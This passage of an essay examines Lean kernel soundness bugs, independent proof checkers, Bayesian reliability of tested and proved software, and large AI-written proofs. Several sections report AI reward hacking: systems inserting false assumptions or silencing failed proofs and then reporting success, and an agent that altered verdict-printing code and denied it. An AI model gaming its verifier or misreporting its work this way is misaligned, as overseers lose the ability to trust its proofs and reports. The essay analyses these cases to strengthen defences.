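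Lean also records its proofs in a form that other programs can check. The main independent checker is nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug seemed minor because an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a false theorem.

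Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Extensive testing has found no exception. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

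Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explained the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The official kernel omitted a check on one part of certain definitions. nanoda made that check but omitted an unrelated one. The disproof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, and it was in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Bailey's checker had its own fix a week earlier, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

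In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against relying on independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a false theorem that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compared proof logs to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He prefers to keep more out of the kernel. In Isabelle, for example, developers derive complicated kinds of definition from a few basic axioms. Lean's kernel has special rules for them, and the July fault was in one of those rules.

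### The search for more bugs

Within weeks, there were cases of the kind Paulson had not known of. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. On 1 August, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of them. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classify three of them as soundness bugs. Later that month, the notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Selsam had found using OpenAI's internal models.

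One of the three bugs was in how the kernel reused earlier results, and nanoda rejected both false proofs that exploited it. Another was in Lean's memory management, which nanoda does not use. The third was in how the kernel classified certain expressions, and nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited it, this time in its current version.

The release notes from July and August describe eight soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and the code it runs on. Lean's developers reported how nanoda, an independent checker, behaved for seven of them, and nanoda had the same fault in one. Independent checking is therefore more useful than Paulson suggested. But he has a good case for smaller kernels, since at least two of the eight bugs were in the same special rule for definitions.

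A fault outside the kernel can also produce a false proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) describes a function in Lean's library whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Combining the two answers in a proof led to a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines. When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean adds an extra axiom to the proof's list of dependencies, so anyone who printed that list could see the problem.

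### A kernel with a proof of consistency

In October, Lean's developers released a version with four additional kernels and a single command to recheck a project with all of them. Two of the kernels were nanoda and lean4lean, and the other two were new. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of the new ones, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

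"Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts is true of some collection of mathematical objects in set theory, called a model. A contradiction cannot be true of anything, so con-leche cannot accept one. The proof assumes that the set theory is itself consistent. This is a substantial assumption because, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent when we also assume that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency.

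The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. If both kernels accept a proof, a compiler error is unlikely to be the reason. Their agreement adds almost no evidence about the algorithm, because they share it.

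The check on con-leche's proof is also circular, because it used Lean's official kernel, whose bugs had prompted the work. A supervised project is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but an AI wrote this proof, and an AI had also helped produce the false disproof in July. The researchers who verified HOL Light addressed the same worry by checking their proof in other systems, and somebody could do that here.

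Running con-leche takes little compute. It executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. The obstacle is the size of recent AI-written proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and de Moura concedes that the current method of running external kernels cannot handle proofs this large.

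### Accidents and deliberate searches

In 2009, Rushby knew of no false theorem that had made its way into a larger project, and he put the doubt about tools at one in 100,000 or less. The false proofs in Lean do not directly contradict him. People built them to expose bugs, and Lean's developers report no project that relied on one. According to the notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the last three bugs matter only for proofs from untrusted sources, because ordinary work would not trigger them.

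But a record without accidents only measures how often people trying to write valid proofs run into a bug. The kernel may have other bugs that those proofs never trigger. A kernel is a program, so the argument about attackers who choose the input applies to it too. Rushby's figure may be right for engineers who want a valid proof, but far too low for someone looking for an invalid proof that the kernel will accept.

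Researchers could test the figure for honest proofs by rechecking old ones with a verified kernel. If 300,000 independently written theorems passed without a rejection, an assessor could be 95 percent confident that the official kernel wrongly accepts at most one in 100,000. De Moura mentions no rejections when con-leche checked Mathlib, which is encouraging, but Mathlib's theorems share definitions and methods, so they are not independent. Such a recheck could not establish how well a kernel would withstand a future AI's search for flaws.

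### What a second checker adds

Let $A$ and $B$ be two checkers. The chance that both accept a given false proof is

$$P(A \text{ accepts}) \times P(B \text{ accepts} \mid A \text{ accepts}).$$

If checkers $A$ and $B$ each accept one false proof in 1,000 and their faults are independent, both accept one in a million. But if a seventh of the false proofs that $A$ accepts exploit a fault that $B$ shares, roughly the proportion among the seven Lean bugs, both accept at least one in 7,000, more than 140 times as many. Seven bugs are too few to establish the proportion, but even a small overlap can make both checkers accept far more false proofs than they would if their faults were independent.

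A deliberate search for faults changes the calculation further, because the risk then depends on the chance that the searcher finds a usable fault in each checker. That chance can be far higher than the chance that an ordinary proof hits one. Kumar's disproof passed both checkers even though their faults were unrelated, because a single proof can exploit two faults. If a searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding a usable fault in each checker, and the two searches are independent, the searcher succeeds with both 25 percent of the time.

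The searches are unlikely to be independent, because the same AI carries out both. Suppose that half of searchers have a strong model that finds a fault in either checker 90 percent of the time, and the rest have a weak model that does so 10 percent of the time. The average is still one half for each checker, but the chance of finding both faults is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41.$$

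In July, people found faults in two checkers within about a week of each other. Breitner suggested a similar explanation, that models strong enough to find the faults had just become available.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. That is reasonable advice, but the proof that passed the official kernel and the current nanoda three weeks later exploited a fault that nobody had yet had a chance to fix. A kernel with a proof of consistency protects better because it removes a whole class of faults.

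### Proofs that an AI has a reason to fake

Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that an AI trained by reinforcement learning could find ways to trick Lean and learn to repeat them, because the training rewards the AI when Lean accepts its proof. Rute gave the example of a file that quietly redefines addition as multiplication and then "proves" that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the statement is true under the new definition.

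Such cheating has already happened. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* mentions an AI system that learned to insert a false assumption, which let its verifier prove anything, and a coding agent that silenced failed proofs in a similar way and then reported success. There is a bet in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* on whether trained models will cheat by exploiting Lean's soundness bugs. One bettor argues that they will, because this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of the Lean bugs by looking for them. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same "malicious" category as deliberate attacks.

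The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. In the earlier tank example, a safe design had a 0.8 chance of getting an accepted proof and an unsafe one a 0.02 chance, which gave a ratio of 40. Suppose that an AI now makes many attempts, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of exploiting a fault in the checker. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds in this way is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n.$$

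Safe and unsafe designs can both get accepted proofs by this route, so the two probabilities move closer together.

| Attempts | Chance of an accepted proof if safe | Chance if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 27 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 7 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 2 |

After 100,000 attempts, an accepted proof provides almost no evidence that the proof is valid, even though the file and the checker's message might be the same as after one attempt. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the checker has a fault they could exploit. A model that learns from partial success could need far fewer attempts to exploit it. If the checker has no such fault, no number of attempts will get an invalid proof accepted.

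The owner can recover most of the weight by rechecking the proof with a kernel that played no part in the AI's training or search. If a seventh of the exploits also work on that kernel, the weight after 100,000 attempts rises from 2 to about 9 decibans. If only one in 1,000 works on it, which is plausible for a kernel with a proof of consistency, the weight returns to almost 16 decibans. The owner has to keep the result of this recheck out of the AI's reward. Otherwise training also rewards exploits of the second kernel, and a proof that passes it is weaker evidence.

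Rechecking does not reduce the original 0.02, most of which came from wrong specifications and false assumptions. If an AI can edit the specification, weakening the theorem may be easier than exploiting the kernel. Someone else therefore has to write the specification, prevent the AI from changing it, and check the list of axioms for anything the AI has added.

### Buzzard's four questions

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard turned similar precautions into four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on his blog, Xena:

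1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. Buzzard expected most of the other developments to pass his tests, but he noted that nobody had yet applied them systematically.

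The first question can be hard to answer even for an expert. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

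That argument works better in mathematics than in engineering. The classification gives a complete list of groups, so a mistake in defining one of them would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove. A mistake in a safety specification often weakens it and makes it easier to prove, as with the tank program that keeps its valve shut forever.

Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

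Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems relied on an axiom that the site had not listed. Thirteen statements on the site's pages also claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels could not have detected.

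Sonny, a pseudonymous author, demonstrated a similar result in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with six deliberately misleading files. Inspecting the axioms exposed two, and rechecking the proof exposed one. The other three passed every kernel and could be detected only by reading the definitions.

A correct formal proof also does not guarantee that the written proof people read is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean can prove the theorem in another way, without exposing a mistake in the original. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. This may not matter to the tank's owner, who needs only the theorem, but it does matter if an engineer uses the written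 explanation to decide which parts of the design are safe to change.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result, like the impossibility results that De Millo and colleagues relied on, concerns the general case. An engineer translating a single sentence about a valve can still resolve an ambiguity by asking the sentence's author what it means.

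### Verified checkers for solvers that nobody trusts

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp describes how he built these precautions into his AI-written verification system. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications. The system accepts a solver's claim that no solution exists only if the solver also produces a proof log that a verified checker accepts. Most kinds of log have two checkers, written by separate agents and verified with different proof tools. After a specification passes review, the system blocks the coding agents from changing it.

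Philipp used the system to recheck the proofs of 20 program packages, including the checkers themselves. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers that these proofs required. They also accepted 15,662 logs from a different kind of solver. But 17 of the packages were examples that Philipp or his agents had written, so the results do not show how much of other people's code the system could handle.

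Testing found soundness bugs in three existing log checkers and five solvers. One of the solvers was Z3, which the pump proof and part of seL4's verification depend on. Z3 returned wrong results for some problems about finite sets, and for some about whole numbers under unusual settings. These results do not show that either proof is wrong, but they confirm that solvers need more scrutiny than small kernels.

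Another solver produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. It ignored instructions to discard some earlier conditions, found a contradiction that depended on one of them, and wrote a correct log of that contradiction. Even a verified checker accepts such a log unless it also compares the log with the original problem.

The most serious defects in Philipp's system were in the material around the checkers. One component confirms that the verification tool's question reaches the solver with its meaning unchanged. Its specification failed four of six reviews, although the component reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent found that two programs read the same text differently, which allowed the system to certify a false claim. In a separate test, Philipp found that a checker could pass verification even if its last lines printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected.

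Philipp then planted 61 defects to see which ones the system would stop. The verified checkers rejected every false log, but 14 defects got past the tools that protect specifications, look for hidden assumptions and detect meaningless tests. He fixed those tools, and they stopped all 14 when he repeated the tests. He acknowledges that this does not show they would stop a new variation.

Philipp had first asked AI agents to attack the system by deception, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. He found the change by inspecting the files.

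The system still relies on a proof assistant's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read its input, and the tool that translates Rust code into logical questions. It uses a version of that tool with three known soundness bugs. Specifications are the largest remaining risk. One checker's specification forbids it to accept a false log but does not require it to accept valid ones, so a checker with a hidden instruction to reject certain valid logs would still meet it.

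Almost all of the agents also used the same AI model, so a reviewer could overlook a mistake for the same reason the author made it. Using different proof tools limits this problem for proofs, but not for specifications or for the programs that read the input. Philipp suggests using a model from a different family for one agent in each pair.

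## How a proof compares and combines with testing

To decide how many trial fillings of the tank a proof can replace, the owner needs to know what a run of successful fillings shows without a proof.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the tank's control system fails on a share $p$ of demands, and that one demand doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 99 percent confidence that $p$ is below one in 1,000, the owner needs enough tests that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

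$$0.999^n \le 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4602.9.$$

The answer is 4,603 fillings without a failure. Bishop and colleagues give 4,602, which is right for an assessor who starts with a *uniform prior*, the belief that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. That belief has the same effect as one extra successful test. At ten minutes a filling, the tests would take about 32 days. A claim ten times as strong, of one failure in 10,000, needs ten times as many tests, which would take most of a year.

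In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out how much testing aircraft software would need. Showing that a system fails on average only once in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years for a single copy. Even that would be too short for 99 percent confidence, since a system with exactly this failure rate has a 37 percent chance of running a billion hours without failing. They also rejected two apparent shortcuts. Models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate of a program under repair still need far too much testing. Combining several separately written programs helps only if they fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take an equally long test.

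Bloomfield and Rushby write that after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another $n$ hours is only about 50 percent. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would take more than a century.

Testing can support modest reliability targets, however. After regulators licensed the Sizewell B reactor, engineers ran its computer shutdown system through a long series of tests that represented real operation. According to Bishop and colleagues, the results supported, with high confidence, a failure probability of one in 1,000, which the regulators had already accepted on other grounds.

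### When the test count misleads

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the person or program checking the results recognises every failure. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor is never certain of either, and that the effect of these doubts on confidence is hard to quantify.

Suppose 1 percent of real demands occur just after a power cut, but the testers never fill the tank then. The system might fail on all of those demands, so the 4,603 successes would support a failure probability no better than about 0.011, eleven times the original claim. A proof has an advantage here because it covers the untested demands even if nobody knows how common they are.

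The tests must also be independent. If the owner does 100 fillings a day for ten days, and whether the valve closes in time depends on its temperature, the 1,000 fillings may amount to little more than ten tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative methods described below to cases like this.

A judge that misses half of all failures at random roughly doubles the number of tests required, to about 9,200. A judge that can never recognise a certain kind of failure is worse, because no number of tests will reveal that kind. An overflowing tank is easy to notice, but many software faults are not. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break an implicit rule about how they should work, which rarely causes the crashes that automated tools look for.

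One remedy is to compare a program's behavior with that of an older program. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how engineers replaced the service customers use to reach the Claude models. Users often rely on quirks that no test suite covers, so the engineers compared the new version with the old one and had teams of Claude agents track down the differences. This works well for a replacement that has to behave like its predecessor, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

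A proof likewise misses any kind of failure that its specification doesn't mention.

### Adding a belief in perfection

Unlike the test count, a proof gives a reason to believe that the software may never fail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this belief with a test record. The assessor states only part of a prior belief, and the method calculates the worst result that the stated part allows.

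*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives a reason for such caution. In practice, a robot's operators collect data only from runs without a catastrophe. This data can only increase their confidence, so they need to avoid becoming overconfident.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's probability that the software is perfect. The assessor doesn't say how often it would fail if it were imperfect. Suppose for now that imperfect software fails on a share $p$ of demands. After $n$ demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is

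$$P(\text{fail next}) = \frac{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the software is imperfect, survives $n$ demands and then fails. The denominator is the chance that it survives $n$ demands, whether it is perfect or not. The method uses the $p$ that makes the fraction largest. Spreading the belief over several values of $p$ can't make the result worse, because the result is then a weighted average of the results for the separate values.

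Take $\theta = 0.9$ and $n = 1{,}000$. If imperfect software failed on one demand in ten, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it failed on one in 100,000, it would probably have survived the tests, but it would also be very unlikely to fail next time. The worst value lies in between, at about $p = 0.00104$, where $(1-p)^{1000}$ is about 0.353:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.00104 \times 0.353}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.353} \approx 0.000039.$$

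An assessor with a uniform prior would instead get $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.001, from the same tests. The figure from a 90 percent belief in perfection is about 25 times lower, even though it is a worst case and the uniform-prior figure is not.

The result depends heavily on $\theta$. The right-hand column below shows how many failure-free demands an assessor with a uniform prior would need to reach the same figure.

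| Prior probability of perfection | Worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 successes | Demands needed with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 900 |
| 0.5 | $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 25,000 |
| 0.99 | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 270,000 |
| 0.999 | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.7 million |

If the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the software is perfect, the method guarantees nothing. Such an assessor might have been certain from the start that the software fails on half of all demands, and would then attribute 1,000 successes to luck.

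The tests matter as much as the belief. Before any testing, the worst case with $\theta = 0.9$ is a 10 percent chance of failure. A thousand successful tests reduce that worst-case chance by a factor of about 2,500.

Perfect software never fails, so a single genuine failure means the assessor can no longer rely on the belief that the software is perfect. The assessor cannot use the left-hand column of the table again until someone has repaired the system and made a new case for its perfection.

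### When to pay for a proof and when to pay for tests

When perfection is more likely than not, a simple approximation gives the worst case:

$$P(\text{fail next}) \approx \frac{1}{e \, n} \times \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}.$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and the last factor is the odds against perfection. Doubling the number of successful tests halves the result, and so does doubling the odds in favour of perfection. An accepted proof multiplies the odds in favour by its likelihood ratio, so a proof with a ratio of 40 lowers the result roughly as much as running 40 times as many successful tests.

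In the earlier tank example, the odds that the design was safe were 4 to 1 before the proof and 160 to 1 afterwards. If "safe" means that the design never fails, then after 1,000 successful fillings the worst-case probability that the next one fails is $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$ without the proof and $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ with it. Reaching the lower figure by testing alone would take about 37,000 successful fillings, or more than eight months at ten minutes each.

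Now suppose the proof costs as much as 5,000 fillings. An owner who has already done 1,000 fillings should buy the proof, because 5,000 more would reduce the worst case by only a factor of six. An owner who has done 100 should buy the fillings instead, because they would reduce the worst case by a factor of 51. The two options are equally good at about 140 fillings.

A poor specification can reverse this advice. If the proof's likelihood ratio is only 4, perhaps because the same hurried engineer wrote both the program and the specification, the owner with 1,000 fillings is better off buying 5,000 more.

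The calculation also leaves out parts that wear out. The loose sensor cable in the earlier example causes a failure on one demand in 2,000, which is more than ten times the worst-case figure for software with $\theta = 0.9$ and 1,000 successes. So a better proof would make almost no difference to the tank's safety, but a run of 4,603 fillings would have a 90 percent chance of revealing the loose cable.

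These figures treat $\theta$ as given, so they are too optimistic if the assessor overestimates it. If the right value is 0.9 but the assessor uses 0.999, the reported worst case is about 100 times too low. Tests correct this kind of mistake only slowly, because a program that fails once in 100,000 demands will usually pass 1,000 tests.

### Whether tests can establish perfection

The two-program calculation for a simple monitor requires the probability that the monitor is perfect, rather than its chance of failing next time. If the assessor states only that probability, $\theta$, passing tests does not raise it under conservative inference, because an imperfect program might fail so rarely that it would pass any realistic number of tests.

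Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, therefore ask the assessor for a second belief, about how often the software is likely to fail if it isn't perfect. Suppose an assessor gives perfection a probability of 0.9 and a failure rate of at least one in 1,000 a probability of 0.08. The remaining 0.02 covers rarer failures. In the worst case, the programs in the 0.08 group fail exactly once in 1,000 demands, and the programs in the 0.02 group almost never fail. After 4,603 successes, the probability of perfection is

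$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.01} \approx 0.977.$$

Further testing can raise confidence only to $0.9/0.92$, or about 0.978. The remaining 2.2 percent is the chance that the program has faults that tests would hardly ever reveal. A proof could reduce that chance because it covers rare demands as well as common ones.

The worst case here may be more pessimistic than any real assessor. Zhao and colleagues suggest excluding priors that seem unreasonable, and Zhao's thesis tries this by allowing only smooth distributions from a standard family for imperfect software. This makes the result less pessimistic, but it brings back some of the judgement that conservative inference was meant to avoid, so the assessor has to explain why the excluded priors are unreasonable.

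### Extending confidence as the record grows

When a fleet enters service, the manufacturer needs evidence for only the first stage of operation, not the fleet's whole lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby describe starting with a few aircraft for a few months, then using those aircraft's record to justify the next stage.

Let $r$ be the length of the next stage divided by the length of the failure-free record so far. If $q$ is the chance that an imperfect system would have survived the record, it would survive both the record and the next stage with probability $q^{1+r}$. The chance of a failure during the next stage is then

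$$\frac{(1-\theta)(q - q^{1+r})}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,q},$$

and the conservative assessor uses the value of $q$ that makes this largest. With $\theta = 0.95$, the results are as follows.

| Length of next stage | Worst-case chance of a failure | Chance with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the record | 0.2% | 9% |
| Same length as the record | 1.3% | 50% |
| Ten times the record | 3.6% | 91% |

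This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with 95 percent prior confidence, another $10n$ hours without a failure are likely after the first $n$. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation more generally.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that working in stages might make 10,000 hours of initial testing adequate for an aircraft. But being 95 percent sure beforehand that the software had no critical faults would probably not be enough. If ten aircraft flew 1,000 hours each after the testing, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in that first stage would be 1.3 percent. The target of one failure per billion hours allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance over the same period. To guarantee that, the assessor would have to be about 99.996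 percent sure beforehand.

Working in stages therefore reduces the amount of testing, but the case for safety still depends mostly on the prior belief. It suits a product whose early failures are tolerable better than it suits an aircraft, whose first passengers would fly when there is the least evidence. The tank's owner could leave the overflow pipe in place for the first year and build up an operating record before relying on the controller alone.

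### Two arguments for one claim

Conservative inference combines the proof and the tests in a single calculation. Another approach treats them as two separate arguments, or *legs*, that support the same claim. Bishop and colleagues recall that a British defence standard recommended two different legs but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second adds.

In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood compared a second leg of an argument to a second version of a program, which may fail together with the first. The argument's claim can be false only if both legs are unsound.

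Suppose the proof leg and the testing leg each have a 4 percent chance of a flaw of their own, and there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers misunderstood the tank in a way that undermines both. Each leg alone leaves a doubt of about 5 percent. Independent legs would reduce this to about 0.25 percent. With the shared misunderstanding, the doubt is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.04^2 \approx 0.012.$$

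The second leg reduces the doubt by a factor of four instead of twenty. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the shared assumption, as it did for two programs built to the same requirements. Tests of the tank by a third team would hardly help if they used the same description of how it should behave.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied a proof leg and a testing leg in more detail, using a Bayesian network to model a safety system. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg left the assessor less confident than before.

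This can happen when the tests show too few failures. Suppose the tank's owner needs fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands and is 90 percent sure after the proof that the specification is right. If it is right, occasional sensor trouble makes the system fail on one demand in 2,000, which is good enough. If it is wrong, the system fails on one demand in 100, but the program that judges the tests follows the same specification and overlooks every failure.

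The owner now runs 4,603 tests, and the judge reports no failures. If the specification is right, the owner should have expected about two failures, and the chance of none is only 10 percent. If it is wrong, a clean report is certain. The owner's confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.47.$$

A perfect test record has lowered confidence in the claim from 90 to 47 percent. Two or three reported failures would have been more reassuring, because they would have shown that the judge was working.

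Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether such effects occur when real experts assess real systems. The example requires the assessor to expect some failures from an acceptable system, because an assessor who expects perfection has no reason to be suspicious of a clean record. In either case, the owner can guard against a judge that misses failures with little effort, by deliberately overfilling the tank a few times and checking that the judge reports it. The two legs would also depend less on each other if someone wrote the judge without seeing the specification.

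### Turning random tests into proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a large project that started from existing tests. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that *fuzzes* open-source libraries, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make them crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

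EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how researchers turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a theorem. The theorem is that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points.

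The theorem uses the same entry point and definition of failure as the test, but covers all inputs instead of a sample. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable share of them. Suppose a library crashes only when eight particular bytes of the input have one exact value. Purely random inputs would hit that value about once in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ attempts, which would take some 580 million years at 1,000 attempts per second. Practical fuzzers do better because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they aren't guaranteed to find such a value.

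Fuzzing also doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because it chooses strange inputs, so a million clean runs can't be used in the formula that gave the figure of 4,603 demands. The theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how likely each input is.

The project gives an idea of how much fuzzing misses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian software news site, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, which few organisations could have paid people to write. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines.

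The guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed memory budget and a single-threaded program, so they don't show that the libraries have no bugs. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. An application may also call functions that none of the 239 entry points reach. OpenNET adds that the proofs leave out dynamic linking, which joins a program to its libraries when it starts, and abnormal hardware behaviour.

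When Claude had to patch a library to complete a proof, the theorem applies to the patched code and doesn't protect anyone still using the old version. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for the targets that were not proved.

The theorem also holds for a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing. In one case, the researchers proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard.

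The proofs are stronger evidence that hostile input cannot cause a crash than any amount of fuzzing of the same entry points in the same setting. The time saved by not fuzzing them is better used to test what the theorems don't cover, such as builds for other processors, how several threads behave together, and whether the output is correct.

### Testing the description before proving anything about it

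Tests can also support a proof by checking whether its model matches the real system. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Python has no precise written definition, so the agents compared each translation with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work.

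By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the copied and proved parts made up about 16 percent of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most concerned small faults, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

A proof about one of these copies covers every input, but the evidence that the copy is accurate comes partly from a sample. If a copy agrees with the original on 20,000 randomly chosen inputs, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that they differ on fewer than about one such input in 6,700, but an attacker would look for those inputs. The line-by-line copying and the review are further evidence that the copy is accurate. Without them, the proof would provide little evidence about how the real program handles rare inputs.

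Anthropic's project included a similar check. According to OpenNET, the researchers used AI to write an interpreter for part of the Python language and prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the roughly 850 differences turned out to be known edge cases. The proof alone could not have revealed them, because it related the new interpreter to the description and not to CPython itself.

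Testing the finished product can also expose faults in the code that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

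## How much of an AI system's safety a theorem can cover

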